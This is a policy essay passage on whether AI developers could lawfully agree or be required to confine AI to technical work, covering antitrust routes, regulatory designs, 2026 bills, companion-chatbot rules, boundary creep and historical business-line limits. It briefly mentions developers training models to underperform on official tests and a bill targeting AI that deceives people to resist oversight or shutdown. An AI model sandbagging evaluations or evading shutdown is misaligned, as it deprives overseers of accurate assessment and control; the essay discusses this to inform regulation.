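Antitrust specialists gave similar answers in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked them whether firms that coordinate a slower release of new capabilities should get special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes selected answers but does not give the number of people who held each view. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance from the agencies would be useful. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred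 to regulate AI directly, and a third thought any explicit coordination would need an exemption or guidance.

Some critics suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse". Singh had earlier warned in the antitrust publication ProMarket that Project Glasswing might become a front for a cartel. In that project, Anthropic gave more than 40 companies exclusive access to its Claude Mythos model so that they could find and fix security flaws. Members such as Google could therefore protect their products before smaller rivals could.

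An agreement to forgo general-purpose assistants is less open to the usual suspicion that rivals are limiting output to raise their profits, because these developers would be giving up most of theirs. But a firm that was already losing in assistants might gain by persuading the leaders to leave that market, especially if it did well in technical AI. Regulators would have to watch for this, and for members raising the price of technical AI once they all depended on it for revenue.

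### Lawful ways to restrict assistants

Developers have several routes that avoid an unprotected agreement, but few of them could cover a ban on a whole class of product.

| Route | Protection from antitrust claims | Could it cover a ban on assistants? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | Strong if the firms have no agreement | Only if each firm chooses to leave by itself |
| Joint lobbying | Strong | No, it covers asking for a ban but not agreeing to one |
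| Business review letter | Limited, since others can still sue | Unlikely |
| Research-venture law | Rule of reason and no treble damages | No |
| Statutory exemption | Depends on the statute | Yes, if Congress writes it broadly enough |
| Mandate | Full, for what the law requires | Yes |

A developer can always decide on its own to sell only technical AI, but it runs more legal risk if its rivals do the same soon afterwards. In the same federal district as *Buist*, a judge ruled on 14 November 2026 that consumers could proceed with a lawsuit against the memory-chip makers Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, according to The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the three companies acted together to cut production of ordinary memory, drop older product lines and switch to a more specialised kind of memory. The companies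 say they acted independently. The judge did not find that they had conspired, and in 2022 an appeals court had upheld the dismissal of similar claims against them. Developers that left the assistant market at about the same time could still expect to spend years defending their decisions in court.

Antitrust law lets companies campaign together for a law even if it would hurt their competitors. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, in a case about railways that had lobbied against truckers. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that the *Buist* plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. But developers would lose this protection if they agreed to stay out of the market while they waited for the law.

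In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. The department can act quickly, and during the Covid-19 pandemic it cleared several joint efforts to supply protective equipment and medicine. Those efforts increased supply, however, while an agreement to forgo general-purpose assistants would reduce it. A favourable letter also leaves the department, private plaintiffs and the states free to sue later. New guidelines would leave them free to sue too, though courts might find the guidelines persuasive. The agencies withdrew their old guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began consulting on new ones in February 2026.

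The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research, which could include shared work on testing whether a model has learned about people. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and the act can limit damages to actual losses. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. He suggests that Congress amend it to allow restrictions tied to a demonstrated risk, through a temporary and reviewable process. Such an amendment might cover a pause after a dangerous discovery, but a permanent ban on assistants would not fit easily.

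The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill before the U.S. Senate, goes further. Proposed in 2026 by Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, it would exempt from antitrust law agreements that delay or limit the development, release or use of AI to reduce certain security risks. These include weapons development, attacks on critical infrastructure, and AI that makes it substantially harder for people to oversee or shut it down, including by deceiving them. The last risk is close to the reason some researchers want human-blind AI. The bill sets no time limit on an agreement. It bars firms from dividing a market between them only under its exemption for sharing information, not under its exemption for limiting AI.

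As worded, the bill could cover a restriction agreement. The developers would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand, naming the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the agreement served another purpose. A developer that expected to gain from its rivals' departure could have trouble proving this. A developer that wanted to ban companion chatbots because they make people lonely could also have trouble, since the bill doesn't list loneliness among its risks.

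The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the listed security risks overall. Officials might argue that customers would turn to Chinese firms if US firms agreed not to offer assistants, so the exemption would be most open to challenge when suppliers outside the agreement were strongest. If the exemption did apply, developers could then write penalties into their contract, although US courts refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far above the loss that a breach is likely to cause.

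A mandate would avoid these problems, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but saw no sign in June 2026 that Congress was about to pass one. Even under a mandate, developers could not safely agree to do more than it required. If a law banned companion chatbots and permitted coding agents, a private agreement to withdraw coding agents could still be challenged under Section 1.

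## Laws that would confine AI to technical work

Developers that obeyed a mandate would avoid the antitrust risk of a private agreement, but legislators would first have to decide exactly what to prohibit. They could act at six points.

| Where the law acts | What it bans | Who must prove what | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Training on conversations, fiction and other records of people | The developer proves where all its data came from | Almost everything built from a language model, including many theorem provers |
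| Measured capabilities | Models that score above a limit at predicting or persuading people | The developer or a licensed tester proves that the model scores below it | Technical models that picked up the ability by accident |
| Combination of capabilities | Models that have several risky properties at once, such as autonomy and breadth | The developer proves that at least one is missing | Research agents that work alone across many sciences |
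| Permitted uses | Sales for any purpose not on a list of technical ones | The seller declares the purpose, and the regulator proves a breach | Technical uses that nobody thought to list |
| User interface | Open-ended conversation, personas and human-like voices | The regulator proves that the product converses | Help for customers who can't write a formal specification |
| Licence tied to computing power | Large training runs without a licence that limits the model to technical work | The developer reports its computing power and shows that it meets the terms | Large scientific models whose developers can't get a licence |

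A company might want a model that proposes new drugs to read clinical notes, the free-text records that doctors keep, to learn why patients stopped taking earlier drugs. This purpose is technical, but to read the notes well, the model has to learn something about both patients and doctors. For example, a doctor who writes that a patient "denies drinking" is reporting what the patient said and may not believe it.

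### Limits on data and computing power

A ban on training data about people would keep the notes away from the model. The company could pay clerks to turn the notes into tables of doses, test results and coded side effects. The model could then learn that many patients stopped taking a drug, but often not why they stopped.

A developer could most easily comply in form only by having a general-purpose assistant rewrite the notes, or invent similar ones, and calling the result synthetic data. The new model would still learn about people, but indirectly. China's 2026 rules on human-like AI regulate training data for other reasons and would not keep human behaviour out of a model. Providers must obtain training data lawfully, assess the safety of synthetic data, and get separate consent before training on sensitive personal information from users' chats, according to Latham & Watkins' *China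 Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

A stricter law would have to trace synthetic data to the model that produced it, and then to that model's own data. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, has proposed similar tracing for computing power. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues that governments should prevent the development of AGI and superintelligence. In the essay's appendixes, he includes the computing power used to train the original model in a fine-tuned model's total. If a model learned from a larger model's outputs, he also includes the computing power used to train the larger model.

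Aguirre's sample plan would make US developers register any training run above 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, basic steps of arithmetic). It would ban runs above 10^27 FLOP and limit how fast a finished model could run. *Taking control* (2023) proposed a much lower global cap of 10^24 FLOP, around the size of ChatGPT at the time. None of these limits depends on what the model is for, so a law to confine AI to technical work would have to make the model's purpose a condition of the licence.

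If the company trained its drug model from scratch with 10^21 FLOP, with or without the notes, it would not have to join Aguirre's register. If it instead fine-tuned a general model that had taken 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, it would have to register. This makes sense, because most of the drug model's knowledge of people would then come from the general model. But a companion chatbot might also need little enough computing power to stay below the threshold.

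A developer could comply in form only by training a model just under the limit and letting it use more computing power on each answer. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that regulators also monitor computing power used after training, along with data and new algorithms. Better algorithms would also weaken any fixed limit. Aguirre cites a finding that the computing power needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a developer could achieve with 10^25 FLOP what had taken 10^27 five years earlier.

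*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) and the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* both recommend using computing power only as a first filter. A regulator could use a licence based on computing power to decide which developers to inspect, but not to determine whether their models had learned to do chemistry or to hold a conversation.

### Limits on what a model can do

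A law could test for human modelling directly, for instance by measuring how well a model predicts what a person believes or how often it changes someone's mind. The drug model would pass if it found side effects in the notes but was bad at predicting what the patients believed. But it would be more likely to fail as it got better at reading the notes.

A developer could easily get round the limit by training its model to do badly on the official tests, or by choosing a lenient tester. Reports to regulators have a similar weakness. After California passed SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, Anthropic wrote one framework for the state and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi took this as a sign that a company can send one document to the government and follow another.

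Aguirre would regulate combinations of capabilities. He thinks the greatest dangers come from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. By intelligent, he means matching human experts at the tasks a model does best. A system strong in only one of the three would face light rules. A system strong in two would need registration, independent audits and an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that the risk is acceptable. A system strong in all three would need approval before training, and its developer would be liable for harm even after taking reasonable care. Executives could face personal liability for gross negligence.

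He does not ban the combination below his computing limits, but he expects the liability to deter companies until they can control such systems. A developer could avoid this liability by persuading an agency or an accredited auditor that its system was weak, narrow or passive (able to do little without direct human control).

Aguirre classifies AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure model, as intelligent but not general. The drug model would start in the same category. If the company rebuilt it on a language model so that it could read notes, the drug model would probably count as general too and need the audits. If the model also ran experiments unsupervised, it would need approval before training.

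The easiest way to evade the rules would be to sell a passive model and let another firm add the software that makes it autonomous. Aguirre anticipates this by counting what a system could do after a modest modification. A developer could also sell a weaker product. He rates GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, as strong only in generality, so a tutor or companion built on it would face light rules. An autonomous human-blind system that outperformed scientists in many fields would face the strictest rules. Aguirre's scheme may be a good way to prevent AGI, but it would not confine developers to technical work.

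### Limits on how people use it

Under a law that listed permitted uses, the drug model would pass, even with the notes included, because drug design is technical work. The company could even use a general-purpose model, as long as it sold or used it only to design drugs. This would avoid most of the drawbacks of the other designs, but the model might contain as much knowledge about people as any assistant. A developer could nominally comply by writing "for research use only" in its terms and never checking what customers did. The list would probably also grow as companies asked for exceptions.

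An interface rule would ban conversation instead. The drug model could accept a file describing one molecule and return a file describing another, but the clinical notes are in ordinary language, so the law would need an exception for documents. A customer could then upload a letter asking for advice and label it a clinical note. A developer could also sell access to a model without a chat window and let a separate company build one. The rule would have to cover both companies, or the developer could stay in the assistant market as a supplier.

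### Bills and principles from 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a far stricter bill in September 2026. It would ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count. Developers would have to pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had set rules. Individuals who broke the ban could spend 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

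Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill. Their summary does not specify which humans a system has to match. The ban might already cover the best assistants on sale if the standard is average adults, but it would still allow most AI tutors and sales agents if the standard is leading experts. Under either standard, it could prohibit a human-blind system that was good enough at many sciences.

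That November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Under his plan, frontier developers (those building the most capable models) would assess risks before training a new model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed third parties would test it. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Developers could not use a much more capable model to help build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Regulators could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

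Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and that Amodei preferred capability thresholds to caps on computing power but did not say where to set them. A regulator with these powers could most easily turn his framework into a mandate for human-blind AI by adding the ability to manipulate people to the list. But according to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, argued that nobody can yet reliably determine a model's future dangers, and feared that dangerous development would continue with official approval.

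The three proposals, Aguirre's, Sanders and Casar's, and Amodei's, all restrict how powerful AI becomes or how fast it improves. None bans models of humans as such. A developer could obey Amodei's principles and still earn all its revenue from assistants.

Some related proposals might push developers further into that market. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that if a law limited the computing power used for new models, companies could earn revenue by using the rest to run their existing ones. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would encourage companies to move computing power and staff from dangerous automated AI research into work such as running models and developing new applications. These plans would cost developers much less than a restriction agreement, because developers could keep selling to people while slowing down.

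### Laws that already limit human-facing AI

Governments have banned some human-facing uses of AI without banning the models behind them. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break this ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

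The ban covers only inference from biometric data, such as faces and voices. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a call centre can't use voice analysis to track employees' anger, but the ban doesn't stop it from tracking customers' anger that way. The ban also doesn't cover an assistant that guesses an employee's mood from typed messages. The Act's effect on companies is hard to isolate. Microsoft, for instance, said in 2022, two years before the Act became law, that it would retire tools that inferred emotions from faces.

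China's rules of July 2026 cover more of the consumer market. They apply to services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They are narrower than an earlier draft, which covered any emotional interaction, as Jia and Long explained in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins lists customer service, work assistants, education and scientific research among the services the rules exclude. Providers can't offer virtual partners or relatives to children, and they must not induce emotional dependence in anyone. They must submit a safety assessment before launching a service, and app stores must check that they have.

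Companies responded quickly. According to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*, ByteDance's Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, with more than 300 million monthly users, announced that it would shut down its custom personas on the day the rules took effect. Alibaba's Qwen announced a similar shutdown, and Tencent's Yuanbao had removed such a feature in June.

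ByteDance and Alibaba seem to have removed more than the law required. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that users had built tutors as well as companions with these features, and they protested at losing their chat histories. ByteDance kept its main assistant, Doubao, and moved the regulated product to a separate companion app. Doubao's notice sent users there, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*.

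The largest fine under the new rules is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, which is very little for ByteDance. The company was probably more worried that officials could suspend its service or make app stores remove it. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), published in a Chinese social science journal, Dong and Wang argue that the rules still don't define key terms or regulated companies clearly enough. They recommend a general definition with a list of examples, and separate duties for direct and indirect providers. A mandate would need the same distinction to reach a developer that supplied models to someone else's companion app.

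US states have mostly left companion chatbots on sale and regulated how they behave. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires similar safeguards and adds protections for children. In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), Xin contrasts this approach, which leaves most choices to the user, with China's attempt to shape the relationship between user and chatbot.

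Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. It was also facing lawsuits from families, so the new laws were probably only part of the reason.

Tennessee considered a bill much closer to a ban on building AI for people. The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 1455 / Senate Bill 1493* (2026) would have made it a felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support, act as a companion or simulate a human being. Its definition of a chatbot excluded bots used only for internal research, but the crime covered artificial intelligence in general, so the exclusion might not have protected anyone. The National Law Review warned that the bill would criminalise core features of almost every major chatbot.

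Tennessee legislators replaced the ban on training with a study, according to the *Research Plan* (2026) of TACIR, the state commission conducting it. The commission's report is due by 31 January 2027. The only chatbot restriction Tennessee passed that session stops a chatbot from presenting itself as a qualified mental health professional. Its sponsor said professionals could still use AI, LexBlog reported. This restriction is much narrower than the training ban, though one state's decisions can't show how Congress would vote.

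### Who would pay for a mandate

David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win regulations that would hurt start-ups. His argument rests on fixed costs. If compliance cost every developer $5 million a year, a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half of it on compliance, while Anthropic, at its third-quarter pace, would spend less than 0.01%. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, made a similar complaint about Amodei's principles, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He thought that rules suited to companies with large legal teams would let those companies shut newcomers out.

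Amodei's answer is to regulate only frontier developers. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether revenue-based exemptions spare them the burden. If a ban on general-purpose assistants exempted small developers, they would also take over the market that large ones had to leave. Legislators could avoid this only by applying the ban to every developer and keeping compliance costs low.

An interface rule would be cheap to follow, since a small developer could comply by not building a chat window. Requirements to trace every dataset or pay for outside tests would favour large developers much more. The ban itself would cost large developers the most, because they would lose far more revenue from assistants, so Sacks's objection is strongest against the tracing and testing requirements.

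A ban would also take away something that more than a billion people value enough to use every week. TACIR cites a study by the research organisation RAND which found that about one in eight teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or mental health advice. Some of them may have nobody else to ask. Pupils would also lose more from a ban if their parents can't afford a tutor.

Supporters of a ban could reply that if an assistant's knowledge of people made a catastrophe more likely, everyone would be exposed, including those who never used one. That risk would justify a ban only if human-blind AI were much safer, and Kumar and Garrabrant offered arguments for that rather than measurements. Legislators could instead copy China by banning the most intimate products and allowing tutors and work assistants. That would preserve most of the benefits, but developers would go on building models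 that understand people.

### What officials could check from outside

A regulator could enforce an interface rule by buying a product and talking to it. Advertisements and app-store listings would also reveal many banned uses, though not what business customers did with a model on their own computers.

Tests on a finished product could show that a model exceeded a capability limit, but they couldn't confirm that it stayed below one, because its developer might have trained it to do badly on them. Officials would therefore also need access to the model's internal parameters. Officials could often see that a product was autonomous or general, but Aguirre's rules also depend on what it could do after modification. Training data and computing power leave no reliable trace in a product, so checking them would require the developer's records or reports from data centres and chipmakers.

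The interface and use rules are the easiest to enforce, but they do the least about the dangers that worried Kumar and Garrabrant. A model that accepts only descriptions of molecules can still contain a great deal of information about people. These rules could nevertheless do a lot to prevent defection, because a regulator could quickly identify and fine anyone who sold a mass-market assistant. A regulator that looked only at products would miss a developer that trained a general model in private and used it only for its own research.

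## How technical tools grow into general assistants

A regulator could easily spot a technical developer that launched a mass-market assistant. It would have more trouble spotting boundary creep, the gradual widening of a product beyond the domain it was permitted to serve. The developer adds one feature at a time, each for a sensible reason, and ends up selling a general-purpose assistant even if nobody decided to enter the human-facing market.

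Suppose a developer sells a human-blind model that designs battery electrolytes. Chemists dislike writing formal specifications, so they ask for a box where they can type "something that won't catch fire in a hot car". The designer model can't interpret this, so the developer connects it to a general language model. The chemists also have to explain their results to managers, and the language model can already draft those reports. When the battery maker's customers send in questions, the language model can answer those too. The first feature took work to build, but the later ones took almost none because the developer reused a model that could do more than the product needed.

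Creep is also harder to punish than defection. In the five-firm example, members who hold back get 35 a year, including 30 from safety, and they get 25 if the agreement collapses. Suppose each small step by one firm lowers every other member's safety payoff by 1 a year. After nine steps the others still get 26, so they would rather tolerate the creep than end the agreement. They could match each step instead, but then the whole industry would creep.

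### From coding agents to office work

Anthropic and OpenAI have both turned coding agents into tools for general office work. Neither had promised to stay within coding, so their products show how fast a tool's uses can expand without such a promise, but they don't show how well developers would keep one.

On 24 February 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Code for developers, who ran it by typing commands in a terminal. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* called it the company's "first agentic coding tool". To write software, the agent had to find files, edit them and run programs on the user's computer. With the same access, it could read spreadsheets, search the web and write documents. By September, Anthropic's staff were using it for research, note-taking and making videos, according to *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK*. The company renamed the underlying toolkit from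 the Claude Code SDK to the Claude Agent SDK.

Customers had done much the same. According to Anthropic's *Cowork*, developers started by using Claude Code for coding and "then quickly began using it for almost everything else". In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, which was built on the same foundations but meant for people who don't program. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, Willison (2026) said he had long considered Claude Code a general agent disguised as a developer tool, which would mean that Anthropic mostly had to change the interface.

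By the end of that month, Cowork had 11 plugins for jobs including law, finance and biology research, according to Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026). The sales plugins researched prospective customers and automated follow-ups. In less than a year, a coding tool had grown into a product that helped with selling, a use that a restriction agreement would almost certainly forbid. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* later reported that the "vast majority" of Cowork use came from outside engineering teams, though the non-engineering teams mostly used it for supporting work such as project updates.

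Anthropic then began merging Cowork with its ordinary chat assistant on 16 September (Hall, 2026, *Anthropic merging Claude Cowork with chat*). Large organisations got the combined version in October. *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat and Cowork for Enterprise Users* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that it was off by default for existing customers, but that Anthropic planned to turn it on by default on 16 November. After that date, a company that had bought the narrower tool would get the broader one unless it opted out.

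OpenAI's Codex started with tighter limits. When it launched as a software engineering agent on 16 May 2025, it worked in a sealed environment without internet access. OpenAI let users turn on internet access 18 days later, according to an update to its *Introducing Codex* (2025). In April 2026 the company let Codex operate any application on a user's computer and remember the user's preferences. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) justified much of this as help for developers, who can use an agent that clicks through an app to test it, but such an agent can also click through someone's email.

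In June, OpenAI added plugins for sales teams, investment bankers and other professions. Non-developers already made up about 20% of Codex's more than 5 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Codex for every role, tool, and workflow* (2026). On 9 July the company introduced ChatGPT Work, an office agent built with Codex technology, and began merging the Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app (OpenAI, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, 2026). The Standard's *OpenAI unveils long awaited super app as rivalry with Anthropic intensifies* called ChatGPT Work a direct answer to Cowork, in a contest for business customers. By November, OpenAI planned to move Work into ordinary chat while keeping Codex separate within the app, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT could soon do much more than answer questions*.

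Non-developers seem to have started using Codex, a coding tool, for other work before OpenAI built much for them. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reported that the number of individual non-developers using Codex each week rose 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. The starting number was probably very low, and nobody outside the company has checked the figure. But nearly all of that growth came before OpenAI released its profession-specific plugins. A developer bound by an agreement could truthfully say that it had sold a coding tool and its customers had found other uses for it. To prevent this, the agreement would have to make developers monitor how customers use their tools.

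Both companies also started with general models. The first Codex model was a version of OpenAI's o3 optimized for software engineering, so OpenAI didn't have to teach it about office work from scratch. An agreement that covered only sales would still let members build technical products from general models. If the agreement also barred members from building or using general models, a technical product could expand much less into general assistance unless its developer deliberately retrained it.

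### When a science model learns to chat

Google has moved some of its drug-discovery models in the same direction. In 2024 its researchers described Tx-LLM, a language model they had fine-tuned to predict properties such as whether a molecule is toxic. They followed it in March 2025 with TxGemma, which had prediction and chat versions. They added general instruction data to the chat version's training, which let chemists ask why the model predicted that a molecule was toxic and follow up with further questions.

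Google accepted somewhat worse predictions in the chat version of TxGemma to make the model easier to talk to, although it kept offering the other version. TxGemma is still a tool for drug research, so adding chat to a technical tool doesn't have to turn it into a companion or a sales agent. But its developers started from a general language model, and once a chemist can talk to it, a regulator would find it hard to decide which other kinds of questions to prohibit.

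### Why tools might become agents

Holden Karnofsky suggested in 2012 that developers could build advanced AI as a tool. He compared it to Google Maps, which shows a route and lets the driver decide whether to take it. Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents, which act on their own conclusions, would outcompete such tools.

Gwern gave two reasons for developers to turn tools into agents. Agents are worth more to customers because having a person approve every step is slow and expensive. Agents can also become more intelligent, because a system that chooses which data to collect and which calculations to spend time on should learn more than one that waits for people to choose. Even a developer that wanted only accurate answers would therefore have a reason to build an agent.

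In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, argued that developers could provide a very wide range of abilities through many specialised services, each with a limited task, without needing a single general agent. A developer could therefore automate a lot of valuable work without letting any one product do everything. But the developer would still need a way to turn a customer's vague request into tasks for those services, and a general language model is probably the cheapest option.

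An objection that bears more directly on a restriction agreement is that an agent doesn't have to know about people. A laboratory system that picks its own experiments is an agent even if it knows only about crystals. Gwern's argument gives good reason to expect tools that know nothing about people to become more autonomous, but it doesn't show that they will learn to model people. The pressure to add that ability comes from customers, whose work nearly always involves other people.

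### Earlier limits on what companies could sell

US authorities have confined large companies to one line of business before. In 1949 the government sued AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, to make it sell its equipment maker, Western Electric. Under a 1956 settlement, or consent decree, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stick to regulated communications, with a few exceptions such as government work. It also had to license its existing patents, free of charge to almost everyone.

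The limit kept AT&T out of the commercial computer business for about 25 years, even though its researchers had invented the transistor. Martin Watzinger and colleagues (2020) found that other companies, especially young ones, built more inventions on the newly free patents, mostly outside telephone equipment. That benefit came from the licences more than from the limit on AT&T's business.

The distinction between communications and computing then became less clear. In the 1970s AT&T offered the Dataspeed 40/4, a terminal that could store, edit and send text. Staff at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rejected it as data processing, but the commissioners overruled them and won in court after IBM challenged the decision. In 1980 the FCC decided to let AT&T sell computing services and equipment through a separate subsidiary, because it thought the two technologies had become too hard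 to tell apart. A court agreed the next year that the decree permitted this. The 1982 settlement that broke up AT&T replaced the old limit.

The breakup created seven regional Bell companies, which began operating in 1984 with monopolies over most local calls. The settlement barred them from long-distance service, information services and equipment manufacturing, to stop them from using those monopolies against competitors. They also couldn't enter any other business without a waiver from the judge, Harold Greene. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to roughly half by the mid-1990s. The ban on the Bell companies contributed to this decline, as did a rule requiring them to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms.

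Greene granted many waivers where he saw little risk to competition, and in 1987 he dropped the general ban on other businesses. He wanted to keep the ban on information services, but lifted it in 1991 after an appeals court told him to apply a more lenient test. Congress replaced the remaining limits in 1996, but a Bell company still had to open its local network to competitors before it could sell long-distance service to its local customers. None got permission until December 1999.

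The Glass–Steagall Act of 1933 set an older boundary, in banking. It largely separated commercial banks, which take deposits, from firms that underwrite securities, which means buying new shares or bonds from the issuer and selling them to investors. J.P. Morgan stayed a commercial bank, and some of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley. The separation lasted for decades, but it may not have protected investors much. Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan (1994) found that securities underwritten by commercial banks before the Act defaulted less often than similar ones from independent investment banks.

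The Glass-Steagall Act barred banks from affiliating with a company "engaged principally" in securities work. In April 1987 the Federal Reserve decided that this wording allowed bank groups to own subsidiaries that earned up to 5% of their revenue from underwriting and dealing in securities that banks couldn't handle themselves. The banks had asked for this because their large corporate customers were increasingly borrowing from investors instead. Paul Volcker, the Fed's chairman, voted against the decision. The Fed raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and to 25% in December 1996, when it argued that experience had shown the lower limit to be needlessly strict.

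The amount of restricted work allowed grew faster than the percentage limit. A subsidiary that earned $950 million from permitted work, such as trading government bonds, could earn $50 million from restricted work under the 5% limit. At 10% it could earn about $106 million, and at 25% about $317 million, more than six times the original amount. In 1998 Citicorp merged with Travelers, an insurance group that owned a large securities firm. Congress repealed the ban on affiliation the following year.

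### Which kind of boundary lasts

| Boundary | Kind of limit | How long it held | Who relaxed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and securities firms | Structural separation | 54 years to the first 5% allowance | Federal Reserve |
| AT&T and regulated communications | Closed list of uses | 24 years to the FCC's decision | FCC, with a court's approval |
| Bell companies and long distance | Structural separation | 12 years to the 1996 law | Congress |
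| Bell companies and information services | Ban on one line of business | 7 years | Courts |
| Bell companies and all other businesses | Closed list, with waivers | Under 4 years | Judge Greene |
| Securities revenue up to 5% | Numerical cap | About 2 years | Federal Reserve |
| Securities revenue up to 10% | Numerical cap | About 7 years | Federal Reserve |

Glass–Steagall's separation of banks from securities firms lasted longest by far, but AT&T's closed list lasted twice as long as the separation that kept the Bell companies out of long distance. How long a limit lasted therefore depended on the temptation to escape it as well as on the kind of limit. Banks had little reason to fight Glass–Steagall while their corporate customers still wanted loans, whereas developers would face a large market for assistants from the start.

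A numerical cap would probably be the weakest choice. Officials can raise a number without admitting that they have abandoned the principle, and a cap set as a share of revenue allows more dollars as the company grows. By SemiAnalysis's estimate, capping consumer revenue at 5% of total revenue would have let Anthropic keep its whole consumer business, worth about $4 billion a year.

A closed list is stricter because anything new is forbidden until someone approves it. But the listed activities can grow to cover more. "Communications" came to include computing, and "coding" could similarly come to include most office work. A list also depends on who grants exceptions. A judge or regulator who hears one reasonable request at a time may never have to decide whether to remove the limit altogether.

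Structural separation would probably work best to keep technical tools from gradually becoming general assistants, if the law separated models as well as companies. The developer of the electrolyte tool couldn't share an owner with an assistant company or license that company's language model. A regulator would then check ownership and contracts instead of judging every new feature. Separate subsidiaries wouldn't be enough, since bank groups and AT&T both used them to enter markets that had been closed to them.

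All these limits left the forbidden market to other companies, which had a reason to keep the restricted companies out. IBM opposed AT&T's terminal, and securities firms sued over the Fed's 5% allowance. If every leading developer gave up assistants, no large domestic company would lose sales when one of them gradually returned to the market, so the regulator would have to detect the return without help from competitors.

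## Checking that a model cannot model people

Regulators can find an assistant that is sold openly, because customers have to be able to find it. But they could miss a general-purpose model that a developer trained for its own staff, or fail to notice that a model sold for designing batteries had learned a good deal about the engineers who approve the designs. Regulators would need a different kind of check for each of open sales, internal use and hidden abilities.

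### What rivals and regulators would notice

A system that only its developer's staff use doesn't get the user reports, press coverage, outside tests and scrutiny from competitors that a product on sale does, so outsiders know only what the company tells them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found this problem in European, Californian, New York and proposed US federal rules. California requires regular summaries of internal use but has no independent way to check them. The proposed federal law would let officials demand a company's code, data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but they would first have to know which company to investigate.

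*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that economic and strategic incentives may soon lead developers to keep more of their systems for internal use only. A restriction agreement would strengthen those incentives by making it risky to sell systems openly.

Secrecy makes the detection lag longer. In the five-firm example, a firm with a discount factor of 0.9 stays in the agreement if its rivals can respond to a defection within about 15 months. Rivals might notice a new assistant within days, but to respond they would need to sell one of their own. Rivals that had kept to the agreement would have no general model and might take many months to train one. A defector that trained its assistant in private would have finished training before anyone noticed. It would earn nothing from the assistant market until the launch, though it could use the model to speed up its technical work.

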